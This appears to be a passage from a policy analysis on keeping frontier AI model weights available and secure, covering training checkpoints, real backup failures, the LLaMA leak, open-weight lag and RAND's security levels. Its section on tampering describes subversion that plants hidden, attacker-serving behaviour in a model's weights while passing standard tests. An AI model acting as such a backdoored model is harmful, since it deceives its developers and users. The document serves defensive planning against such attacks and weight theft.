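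An interrupted reinforcement learning run also leaves the owner with much more than an interrupted pre-training run does, because the model already works when this stage begins and the owner could use it at any point during the run. After an attack, the owner would still have the last saved version, which might be missing a few hours or weeks of improvement.

Reinforcement learning requires copying the weights constantly. One group of GPUs updates the weights while others run the model to generate new attempts, and the second group needs the latest version. The Ling Team's software can send a trillion-parameter model from one group to the other in under ten seconds. These copies are in memory and on the same network, so a strike on the site would destroy them all. But engineers who can move the weights around a cluster every few minutes should have little trouble sending a version to another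 city once a day.

The work after pre-training also needs fewer chips, at least in its lighter forms. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model built by another group, on 128 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The run used 50,000 examples and lasted 800 steps, with a save after every 200. It shows that a group with only the weights and a modest cluster can continue training someone else's model, though a run this small doesn't show that 128 chips could produce a large gain in ability. An owner with one surviving copy would be in a better position, because it would also have its own code and staff.

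### Backups that keep the damage

All of this assumes that the saved files are good, but if corruption enters during training, later backups preserve it. Corruption can enter by accident. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), which describes training on an American supercomputer, distinguishes hard failures, in which a machine stops and halts the run, from soft failures, in which a machine produces invalid values while the run continues. If nobody notices, these values spread into the weights and then into the checkpoints. The Aurora team's software therefore checks every processor's results for invalid values. If it finds any, it stops the run and restarts it on a spare machine.

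That kind of damage is easy to recognise because an invalid value isn't a number. A plausible but wrong number is harder to catch. Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error. That count excludes any such errors that didn't interrupt the run.

Deliberate tampering covers a similar range. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes both sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which plants hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think crude changes to the weights would stand out because developers routinely record the validation loss (the model's error on text held back from training) with each checkpoint. Subversion is harder to find because the model may perform normally on every standard test.

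The harm from tampering grows with every day that it goes unnoticed. Suppose that someone begins tampering on day 30 of the 100-day run and the developer finds out on day 75. The developer has to go back to the last clean checkpoint and loses 45 days of training, 1,350 times as much as the 48 minutes it would lose in a sudden power cut. A hidden attack can therefore wipe out far more completed computing than a bomb, although the owner keeps its chips.

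The developer must also have kept a checkpoint from before day 30. Storage costs create some pressure to delete old ones, and *From Detection to Recovery* identifies accumulating checkpoint files as the main reason storage use grew. Keeping every full checkpoint of the example run would take about 42 petabytes, or a little over a sixth of the space in Meta's 2024 system. But the developer doesn't need them all. Keeping one a day would take 1.4 petabytes, or 200 terabytes with only the weights. Some developers already have a place to keep old checkpoints. The survey describes a system that moves them from fast disks to slower ones once engineers have evaluated them and found nothing wrong.

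Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign their checkpoints and verify where each one came from at every stage. A digital signature lets the developer confirm that a file is the one it saved, so an attacker can't replace a good backup with a bad one unnoticed. But a signature doesn't show that the training was clean, because a developer can also sign a corrupted model. If the corruption came from data used since the start of training, there may be no clean checkpoint to go back to.

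A developer may also discover the tampering long after training. In a fictional scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, a company learns nine months after release that a foreign government has subverted its coding model. By then every copy in use is compromised, and each additional copy adds to the clean-up. For a state that wants to deny its rival a reliable model, tampering is more promising than trying to destroy the files, but much less certain, because the attacker needs lasting access and can't easily tell whether the tampering has worked.

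### Keeping the finished weights

Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can keep a copy, so an attack on the developer could not plausibly destroy the model. K2-Horizon's developers released 380 checkpoints, covering every training stage of six models, together with the data, code and training logs. Anyone can download all 68 checkpoints of the largest model, which would take up about 52 TB if each is as large as the final weights.

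Companies that keep their weights private have to preserve them on purpose. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of the models it has publicly released, so those models should remain recoverable years after the company retires them. But a company could honour such a promise for a long time with two copies in one building, and a single attack could destroy both.

Save intervals, file sizes and storage speeds show what backups a developer can make, but not how many backups of a frontier model exist or where they are. Developers have good reason to keep that secret, since an attacker could use the information to choose targets. Without it, an attacker planning to strike in mid-training would have to guess whether the attack would destroy 60 days of work or six hours.

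## When backups failed and when they held: Maersk, South Korea and the Gulf

AI developers seldom disclose where they keep their backups, so the best evidence on how copies fail comes from other kinds of data. That evidence includes several common-cause failures, in which one event destroys several copies. The basic survival formula leaves these failures out.

### One building

On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to keep them away from the computers. One battery sparked a fire that burned out the room. The fire stopped 709 government systems, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the National AI Strategy Committee's plan for rebuilding the state's computing infrastructure.

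The fire itself destroyed far fewer systems. BEST Magazine, a battery trade publication, uses an earlier total of 647 and reports that the fire destroyed 96, while operators shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat. Only one of the 96 had no backup. It was the G-Drive, an online drive where each official could keep up to 30 GB of work files, and it held 858 TB. Reports differ on how many people lost files. *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*, in Government Technology, gives the drive 125,000 users, but *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, in MLex, reports that about 750,000 people were affected.

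Officials blamed the lack of a backup on the drive's size. The Interior Ministry also said, in a statement quoted on the technology forum Hacker News, that the drive's structure did not allow external backups. But 858 TB could be copied over a link of 10 gigabits per second in about eight days, and Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could hold 280 copies of it. A developer could hardly blame size for failing to back up 2 TB of finished weights, though it might for a full archive of checkpoints.

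According to the ministry's statement, the centre backed up most of the other systems every day, both on separate equipment in the building and at a remote facility. A month after the fire, the head of the agency that runs the centre said no substantial data had been lost apart from the G-Drive and data from the day of the fire, as Asia Business Daily reported in *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*.

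It took much longer to get the systems running again. Staff restored the 40 most important ones by the end of October and all 709 by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. The committee found that none of the agency's systems ran at two data centres at once, which would have let one centre take over from the other. An agency official told the committee that staff had to restore data by hand from backups and wait for new equipment. The cabinet initially approved 152 billion won for the recovery, including 130 billion for computing equipment. An AI developer would probably face a similar wait for replacement chips.

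### Several buildings within one attacker's range

Keeping copies in several buildings protects data against a fire in one of them, and cloud companies sell this as a standard service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. A customer who spreads data over several zones should be able to keep working if one fails.

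In early March 2026, Iran struck Gulf states that host American bases, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. AWS announced that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (The Nation, Thailand) cites a Reuters report that the UAE strike was the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company.

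According to AWS status posts reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, the strikes impaired two of the UAE region's three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, and the whole region went offline.

AWS tried for months to recover the data. On 15 September it said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS said the damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. A customer who took the usual precaution of keeping copies in two zones could therefore have lost both if those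 zones were in Bahrain.

After the March strike, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed, Khaleej Times reported in *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). A developer with a finished model would have had plenty of time to send its weights abroad.

The data centres themselves have been out of use for much longer. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS had not restored its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. AWS has promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

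Sites in the same war are unlikely to be independent targets, because an attacker that can reach one can usually reach its neighbours and can return for whatever survived. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might target, according to EnterpriseAM. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain centre, which Iranian state media claimed was destroyed.

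*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to spread out their countries' data centres. The UAE is considering this for a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, which it might divide among sites across the country. Dividing the campus would make the chips harder to destroy all at once. It would do less to protect backups, because the whole UAE is within range of Iranian drones and a disk on another continent would be safer and far cheaper.

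After the Gulf strikes, AWS's main storage service in the UAE was soon able to accept new files and return them. But customers could not reliably read all their older files, and AWS said that full access depended on repairing the damaged infrastructure. Storing a file across several sites may not create several complete copies, because some systems save space by dividing the file so that no site holds all of it. If the owner needs any two of three sites to rebuild a file, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of destroying each site, the file has a 50% chance of surviving. With a complete copy at each site, it would have an 87.5% chance.

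### One network

Keeping backups far apart doesn't help if the same malware can reach every copy. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the network of Maersk, a Danish company whose ships represented nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. A Columbia SIPA case study (2022) traces the attack to two existing tools. EternalBlue, which hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited a weakness in Windows. Mimikatz extracted passwords from a computer's memory, which let NotPetya log in to machines that EternalBlue couldn't break into.

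Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold a map of the network and decide who may use which parts of it. They constantly synchronised their data, so in theory any one could replace all the others. Bekker (2018), quoting WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), writes that this plan had not allowed for an attack that wiped them all at once. Maersk's staff found backups of almost all the company's individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of a domain controller. Without one, they couldn't rebuild the network.

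If NotPetya had a 90% chance of wiping each of Maersk's 150 controllers, the basic formula, which assumes independent losses, would give about a one in seven million chance of losing them all. Maersk came within one machine of that outcome because the controllers ran the same operating system on the same network.

The surviving copy was in an African office, and it escaped the malware because a power cut had already taken it offline. Nobody at Maersk had planned that. WIRED places the office in Ghana, but two of Maersk's former security chiefs, Powell (quoted in Dark Reading) and Banks (in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*), place it in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks says the power cut lasted 48 hours. BTW Media points out that the Ghana account comes from journalists, not an official forensic report.

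Powell says NotPetya's makers designed it specifically to destroy online backups. Other backups survived. Banks recalls that the malware did not infect Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines or storage network, so the company could still restore data from them, but the index to its backups was on an infected server. Maersk recovered quickly once it had the surviving controller. It reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to BTW Media, and put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million.

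### One administrator

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, kept duplicates of its systems in two locations on Google's cloud service. In 2024 Google accidentally deleted both by deleting the fund's subscription to a private cloud, a set of computing resources reserved for one customer, according to a joint statement from UniSuper and Google (UniSuper, 2024).

iTnews reports in *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* that Google's engineers caused the deletion by leaving one field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool. The tool applied a default term of one year, and Google's system deleted the cloud when the year ended. Early accounts suggested that Google had deleted UniSuper's entire account, but Google later clarified that the deletion affected only one of the fund's several private clouds.

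UniSuper also had backups with another provider, which minimized data loss and made it much easier to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. Members were still locked out for about two weeks. The Pragmatic Engineer, in *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, dates the outage from 29 April to 15 May, while Data Center Dynamics reports that members could log in again by 13 May.

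The other provider's backups were safe from this mistake because Google's tool could not delete them. An AI developer could create the same weakness, even without an outside company, by giving one employee's account permission to delete every copy of its weights.

### Adding a shared failure to the formula

Common-cause failures are easy to add to the basic calculation. Let *c* be the probability that one event destroys all the copies, *n* the number of copies, and *q* the chance that a separate attack destroys any one of them. At least one copy survives if the shared event doesn't happen and the separate attacks don't all succeed. If the two are independent, the probability is

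P(at least one survives) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the second factor approaches one and the first doesn't change. With *c* = 0.05, the chance of survival cannot exceed 95%, however many copies the owner makes.

Now suppose that the owner adds an offline copy that the shared event can't reach, and that the attacker has a probability *r* of finding and destroying it. The owner loses the model only if this copy and all the others fail, so the chance of survival becomes

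P(at least one survives) = 1 − *r* × [1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*ⁿ)]

Another option is to divide the copies into groups that share nothing with each other, so that each group has its own 5% risk of a shared failure. The table compares these arrangements against a strong attacker, with *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|
| 10 copies that share a weakness | 61.9% |
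| 44 copies that share a weakness | 94.1% |
| 459 copies that share a weakness | 95.0% |
| 44 copies in two separate groups of 22 | 97.9% |
| 44 copies that share a weakness, plus one offline copy with *r* = 0.5 | 97.0% |
| 44 copies that share a weakness, plus one offline copy with *r* = 0.1 | 99.4% |

An owner with 44 copies gains less than one percentage point by making another 415 of the same kind. It gains almost three by adding one offline copy that the attacker has a 50% chance of destroying, or nearly four by splitting its existing copies into two groups.

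The 5% figure is only an illustration, and these four disasters aren't enough to estimate a better one. They are well known because something went badly wrong, and nobody has counted the comparable backups that worked. Even an accurate figure for accidents would be too low for a deliberate attack, since a capable attacker would look for a weakness that the copies share. If the attacker had a 50% chance of finding one, at least one of 44 copies would survive slightly less than half the time. Adding an offline copy with an independent 50% chance of surviving would raise that to about 75%.

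### Keeping a copy of a finished model

The safest backup is a complete offline copy in another part of the world, kept by people who have no control over the main copies. In Daejeon, an offline disk in the server room would have burned. Distance would not have protected a server on Maersk's network from NotPetya, and moving one of UniSuper's duplicates to a third location would not have helped if it had stayed in the same private cloud. A copy with a second provider can offer some of the same protection, especially against the first provider's mistakes, but it is usually online, and an intruder may be able to reach it with stolen passwords.

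Some events, such as the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere, could affect a very large area. South Korea's committee recommends protecting a data centre at Gongju against such a pulse and against chemical, biological and radiological attack, and reserving it for last-resort backups of government data. An AI developer could get some of this protection by keeping a disk with its model weights on another continent.

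Finished weights are unusually easy to preserve offline because they don't change. Maersk's domain controllers had to record every new user and password, so they needed to be connected to each other, and the malware spread through those connections. South Korean ministries produce new records every day, so even their remote backups missed the data from the day of the fire. But a developer can copy its finished weights to a disk, disconnect it, and still have exactly the same model ten years later.

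The committee recommends that South Korea run its most critical government systems at two centres at once, and copy data to another site in real time for the next two levels down. For the least critical systems, such as public home pages and office messaging, it recommends only backups at a remote site. This last arrangement is the cheapest, and it would be enough to preserve a finished model.

Disks sometimes fail in storage, so the owner has to check them from time to time. The owner can record a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, and compute it again later without connecting the disks to the main network. If even one weight has changed, the two checksums will almost certainly differ.

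An unfinished model is harder to protect this way, because every training step changes the weights. If a developer writes a checkpoint to an offline disk once a week, it could lose a week of training, or 7% of a 100-day run, in an attack that destroys everything else. The networked copies in the Ling-1T example would limit the loss to about six hours, but malware might reach them. A cautious developer would keep both kinds of copy during training and make a final offline copy when the run ends. A developer that later improves the model needs a new disk for each version it wants to keep.

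Offline copies are also slow to restore when the rest of an organisation's systems are gone. South Korea's National Health Insurance Service told the committee that it allows four weeks or more to restore systems from remote backups, and one second to switch to a live duplicate. Restoring a model should take less time than restoring a large insurance system, once the model's owner has suitable chips.

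The owner can test in advance whether its copy works. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned electricity company, has tested its recovery plans by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning. An AI developer could run a similar test by giving a small team an offline disk and a few servers disconnected from the company network, and asking it to get the model running. The team would soon discover if the disk lacked some of the software, or if the only decryption key was on the company network.

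## The LLaMA leak: weights that could not be recalled

In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models spread across the internet. Meta had not planned these copies, unlike backups, which a developer makes deliberately and entrusts to people it chooses. The episode involved no bombing or hacking, but it is probably the best-known case of an owner trying to take a capable model out of circulation.

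### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The family had four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the leak. Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights rather than building a public chatbot on them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes the usual recipients as approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society.

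The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone uploaded a torrent of the models to the forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. Vice called it the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

A torrent lets people download pieces of a large file from anyone who has them and pass them on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The torrent also comes with a checksum for every piece, which the downloader's software uses to check what it receives. A saboteur couldn't easily have spoiled the download with altered pieces, because their checksums wouldn't have matched.

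At two bytes per parameter, the four models take up about 236 GB. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download that much in a little over five hours, and a cheap external disk can hold it.

### What removal achieved

In March 2023 Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about llama-dl, a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub removed the program, which made the weights less convenient to download, but the torrent didn't depend on llama-dl, and the notice had no effect on copies people had already saved. The program's developer, who posts as shawwn, told The Verge that he had got the weights from Facebook itself. If so, quickly removing the 4chan post would still have left another source.

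Takedown notices are slow compared with copying. If each holder passed on one full copy a day, the number of copies would double daily, and Meta would have had to eliminate more than half of each day's total to make the number fall. A notice to a website also can't eliminate copies on private disks.

In a letter dated 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior members of a subcommittee on privacy and technology, questioned Meta's chief executive about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had tried to prevent the weights from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. They also asked to see any takedown notices. They did not ask Meta to retrieve the weights, and they wrote that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

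By then other developers had built on LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford had trained a chatbot called Alpaca from the 7-billion-parameter model. The senators noted that Stanford took down Alpaca's public demonstration soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. But the researchers had already published their training examples and code, so anyone with the LLaMA weights could make something very similar. The developers of Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. The differences were useless on their own, but anyone with a copy of LLaMA could add them to its weights to get Vicuna.

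Meta may not have wanted the copies back very badly. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI". On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence. A more determined owner might have slowed the spread by suing uploaders and pursuing more websites, but it would have had no practical way to search private disks all over the world.

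### Many strangers or a few secret disks

LLaMA's weights survived because many unconnected people had copies. If there had been only 1,000 independent copies, and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survived would have been above 99.99%. The copies had few weaknesses in common because their holders kept them on different machines, in different countries, under different passwords.

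A developer might keep only three secret backups of an unreleased model. If an intelligence service found all three and had an independent 90% chance of destroying each, at least one would survive 27% of the time. A state can also use methods that Meta couldn't, such as malware, burglary and missiles. The LLaMA leak is good evidence that nobody can recall weights that have spread among the public, but weak evidence about whether a state could destroy a handful of disks whose locations a few employees know.

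An owner that expected to lose its last secret copies could publish them. The owner would give up its lead, because the attacker could download the model too, but the attacker could no longer deprive the owner of the model. Two terabytes of weights, enough for a trillion-parameter model, would take just under two days to download over the same home connection. Most people couldn't run a model that large, but they could store it. As with theft, publication might satisfy a rival that feared domination, but not one that feared losing control of the AI.

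### Deletion with the holder's cooperation

Authorities can get rid of a model more easily when they know who holds it and can punish the holder for keeping it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms and to confirm the deletion in writing, under penalty of perjury. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had wrongly collected from children.

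A sworn statement gives a company good reason to comply, since an employee could expose a lie and a court could punish it. It doesn't prove that no copy remains. Between rival states it would be worth much less, because neither could take the other to a court that could enforce it.

An inspector can sometimes confirm that a particular device no longer holds a model. For example, the inspector can send the device enough random data to fill its entire memory and then request the data back. If the device has no hidden memory or outside help, it can return the data only by overwriting whatever was there before. But this test can't show whether somebody had already copied the model to another disk.

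Searching for other disks helps only if the search has a good chance of finding them. Let *p* be the probability the inspector initially gives to a hidden copy, and *d* the chance that the search would find such a copy if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden copy is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* = 0.3 and a very thorough search (*d* = 0.8), the probability falls from 30% to about 8%. But a disk could be in any office or house in the country. If the search has a 10% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 28%. To get it below 1%, the inspector would need a search that finds hidden copies about 98% of the time.

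### Open weights as a floor

A state that lost every copy of its best model could still download one that somebody else had published. Destroying weights can therefore deny the state only the lead its own model had over the best open-weight model. That lead depends on how far open models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favours open models when scores are uncertain. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly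 higher than the earlier leading model's, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent lag of 93 days, as of 3 December. The best open model on that date was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

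The lag is often longer for particular skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on cyberattack tasks. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, but rated its overall ability closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

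General estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, against four to six months on public ones. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for these tests run them badly. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and Epoch AI counts only those with enough published scores. A developer's best internal model may be well ahead of the models in either count.

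### How much an attacker could still deny

A developer whose weights are destroyed loses at most the abilities that published models lack. On Raschka's figures, a developer that lost all its weights on 3 December could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and been about three months behind the best publicly available model. The American government might refuse to use a Chinese model for military work, because the model's developer could have hidden something in the weights. Using Amazon Ergo instead would have left the developer that lost its weights about six months behind. Delaney's forecast of Chinese sabotage requires a delay of at least six months, which an attacker could barely achieve by erasing weights alone.

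These figures measure the gap in ability, and recovering could take more or less time than the gap suggests. The developer would have to repeat its recent training or adapt its methods to a model it hadn't designed. That might go quickly if the developer still had its data, code and chips, and very slowly if it had lost the chips.

Open models also keep improving. If they continue to trail the best public models by about four months, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best public one in about four months. An attacker who destroyed every copy of that model would deprive its owner of its abilities for roughly that long, even if the owner never rebuilt it. Destroying a secret model that was further ahead would gain the attacker more time.

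This forecast depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind American ones. American export controls have made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips, and Western companies are getting better at preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress has depended on distillation. An attack on the data centres of companies that publish weights could further slow the floor's rise but could not lower it, because too many people already have the files.

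Even a small lag may matter greatly to a government that fears an intelligence recursion, because the model that set one off would probably be well above the floor at first. For ordinary military and economic uses, though, a model from a few months earlier may be a reasonable substitute. Such a model may not need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

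### Leaks since LLaMA

No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft or leak of its model weights in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic did expose nearly 3,000 internal documents in March 2026 through a misconfigured publishing system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included draft announcements of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, but the report doesn't mention weights. One draft said that Anthropic had already finished training the model, so a rival that first heard of Mythos from the leak would have been too late to interrupt its training.

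The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan wanted other people to have it, but a government that stole a rival's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer might not notice it, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

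## RAND's security levels: more copies, more chances of theft

Whether a thief could take a model's weights unnoticed depends on how well the developer guards them. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, the usual scale for judging this. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers a system should be able to keep out. The report lists measures for reaching each level, several of which concern copies of the weights.

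| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | What it asks of copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt them and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keep them on servers, never on laptops, and prevent or search for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Keep them in a few centrally managed places, and let at most 20 people make new ones |
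| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Keep each one on physically separate equipment, with a cap on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep each one on a completely isolated network or inside specialised hardware |

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and on a list of 38 attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker might reach the weights. These range from weak passwords to bribed employees and armed break-ins. One vector is any extra copy of the weights that the developer guards less carefully than the main copy. It could be a backup that the security team has neglected or doesn't know about, a checkpoint left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

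RAND found precedents in other fields for theft through extra copies. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, and attackers got into them. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had copies of personal data on 17.5 million people. A developer that keeps one checkpoint a day to protect against tampering will have 100 by the end of a 100-day run, and it has to guard the last few about as carefully as the finished model.

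### Advice that pulls both ways

In 2024, RAND advised developers to keep few copies of their model weights and to store them centrally. This lets a developer monitor every copy, which many of the other controls require. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

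The 2024 report deals only with theft. RAND acknowledges that a model's owner also needs to keep the model available, but leaves that out of scope. A developer could therefore meet the SL3 storage rules while keeping only one copy of the weights, which a fire could destroy.

RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends backups in the appendix that lists all its controls, but not on its main page about deploying models, which covers encryption, access controls and secure servers. In the appendix, RAND advises organisations to back up their weights regularly and store the backups in secure locations. It lists this as a defence against theft, but a backup does nothing to stop a thief. It also recommends backups for recovery after an attack, which is a sound reason.

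Both pieces of advice are right about the dangers they address, but they conflict. A saboteur must destroy every copy, while a thief needs only one, so each new copy protects the owner against sabotage but slightly increases the risk of theft.

### Counting both risks

Let *t* be the chance that a thief steals any given copy, *q* the chance that a saboteur destroys it, and *n* the number of copies. If all these events are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is

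P(at least one stolen) = 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ

The chance that at least one copy survives sabotage is still 1 − *q*ⁿ. With illustrative values of *q* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.02, the two grow very differently:

| Copies | At least one survives | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 33.2% |

The fifth copy adds 3.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and 1.8 to the chance of theft. The sixth adds 1.6 and 1.8, so an owner that considered theft as bad as losing the model would stop at five. The owner would still keep fewer than ten copies with very different priorities, stopping at two if it considered theft ten times as bad as loss and at nine if it considered loss ten times as bad as theft.

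The answer depends much more on how strong the saboteur is. Against one that destroys each copy 90% of the time, an owner needs 44 copies for a 99% chance that at least one survives. If each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft is then 59%. An owner that weighed loss and theft equally would keep only 19 copies, with a 14% chance of losing the model and a 32% chance of having it stolen. Against a nearly perfect saboteur, the owner would need 459 copies, and a thief would almost certainly get one.

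The 2% also has to cover the whole time the owner keeps the copy. If it is a yearly figure, five copies kept for five years carry a 40% chance that at least one is stolen. An owner can limit this risk by deleting spare copies of obsolete models, since a rival would gain little from stealing or destroying them.

### Shared weaknesses and weak copies

Copies that share a weakness are easier to destroy together, but they may be harder to steal. Suppose an owner keeps 20 copies behind one security system, and an attacker who gets past it can reach all of them, while one who doesn't can reach none. With the same figures as before, the chance of theft falls from 33% to 2%, because the thief has one chance instead of 20. But the chance that a saboteur destroys every copy rises from almost nothing to 50%.

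Separating the copies guards against common-cause failure, but it lets a thief try each place in turn.

In practice, some copies are better protected than others. If four copies each have a 2% chance of theft and a neglected fifth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is stolen is 26%, compared with 9.6% if all five have a 2% chance. The neglected copy may not help after an attack either, if nobody remembers where it is. RAND therefore has good reason to worry more about copies the developer has lost track of than about how many copies the developer has approved.

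Fake copies avoid the trade-off because their owner loses nothing if a thief takes one. One of RAND's SL3 measures is to put fake weights on a poorly secured server that raises an alarm when anyone opens the files. Many experts doubt that such traps work, but a convincing fake might also distract a saboteur from the real copies.

### Many encrypted copies and few keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key. RAND asks for encryption at every level, with a 256-bit key from SL2 upwards. Such a key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes. An owner can keep many encrypted copies of the model at little risk as long as a thief can't also get the key.

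The owner then has to decide how many copies of the key to keep. Suppose it has 20 encrypted copies of the weights and a single key, and the key faces the same 50% chance of destruction and 2% chance of theft as each copy. The chance that a thief gets both the key and a copy of the weights is only 0.7%. But the model's chance of survival falls to 50%, because the copies are useless without the key. With five copies of the key, the chance of survival rises to 96.9% and the chance of theft to 3.2%. Five unencrypted copies of the weights would have the same chance of survival but three times the risk of theft.

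The encryption key is the natural target for both thieves and saboteurs. A saboteur who erases every copy of it destroys the model, even if all the disks are intact. RAND's SL5 measures increase this danger by ruling out any other way to recover the data, so an owner that loses the key loses the weights for good. That makes sense against thieves, who could use a recovery system to get the weights. An owner that also fears sabotage would have to protect the key as carefully as it once protected the model.

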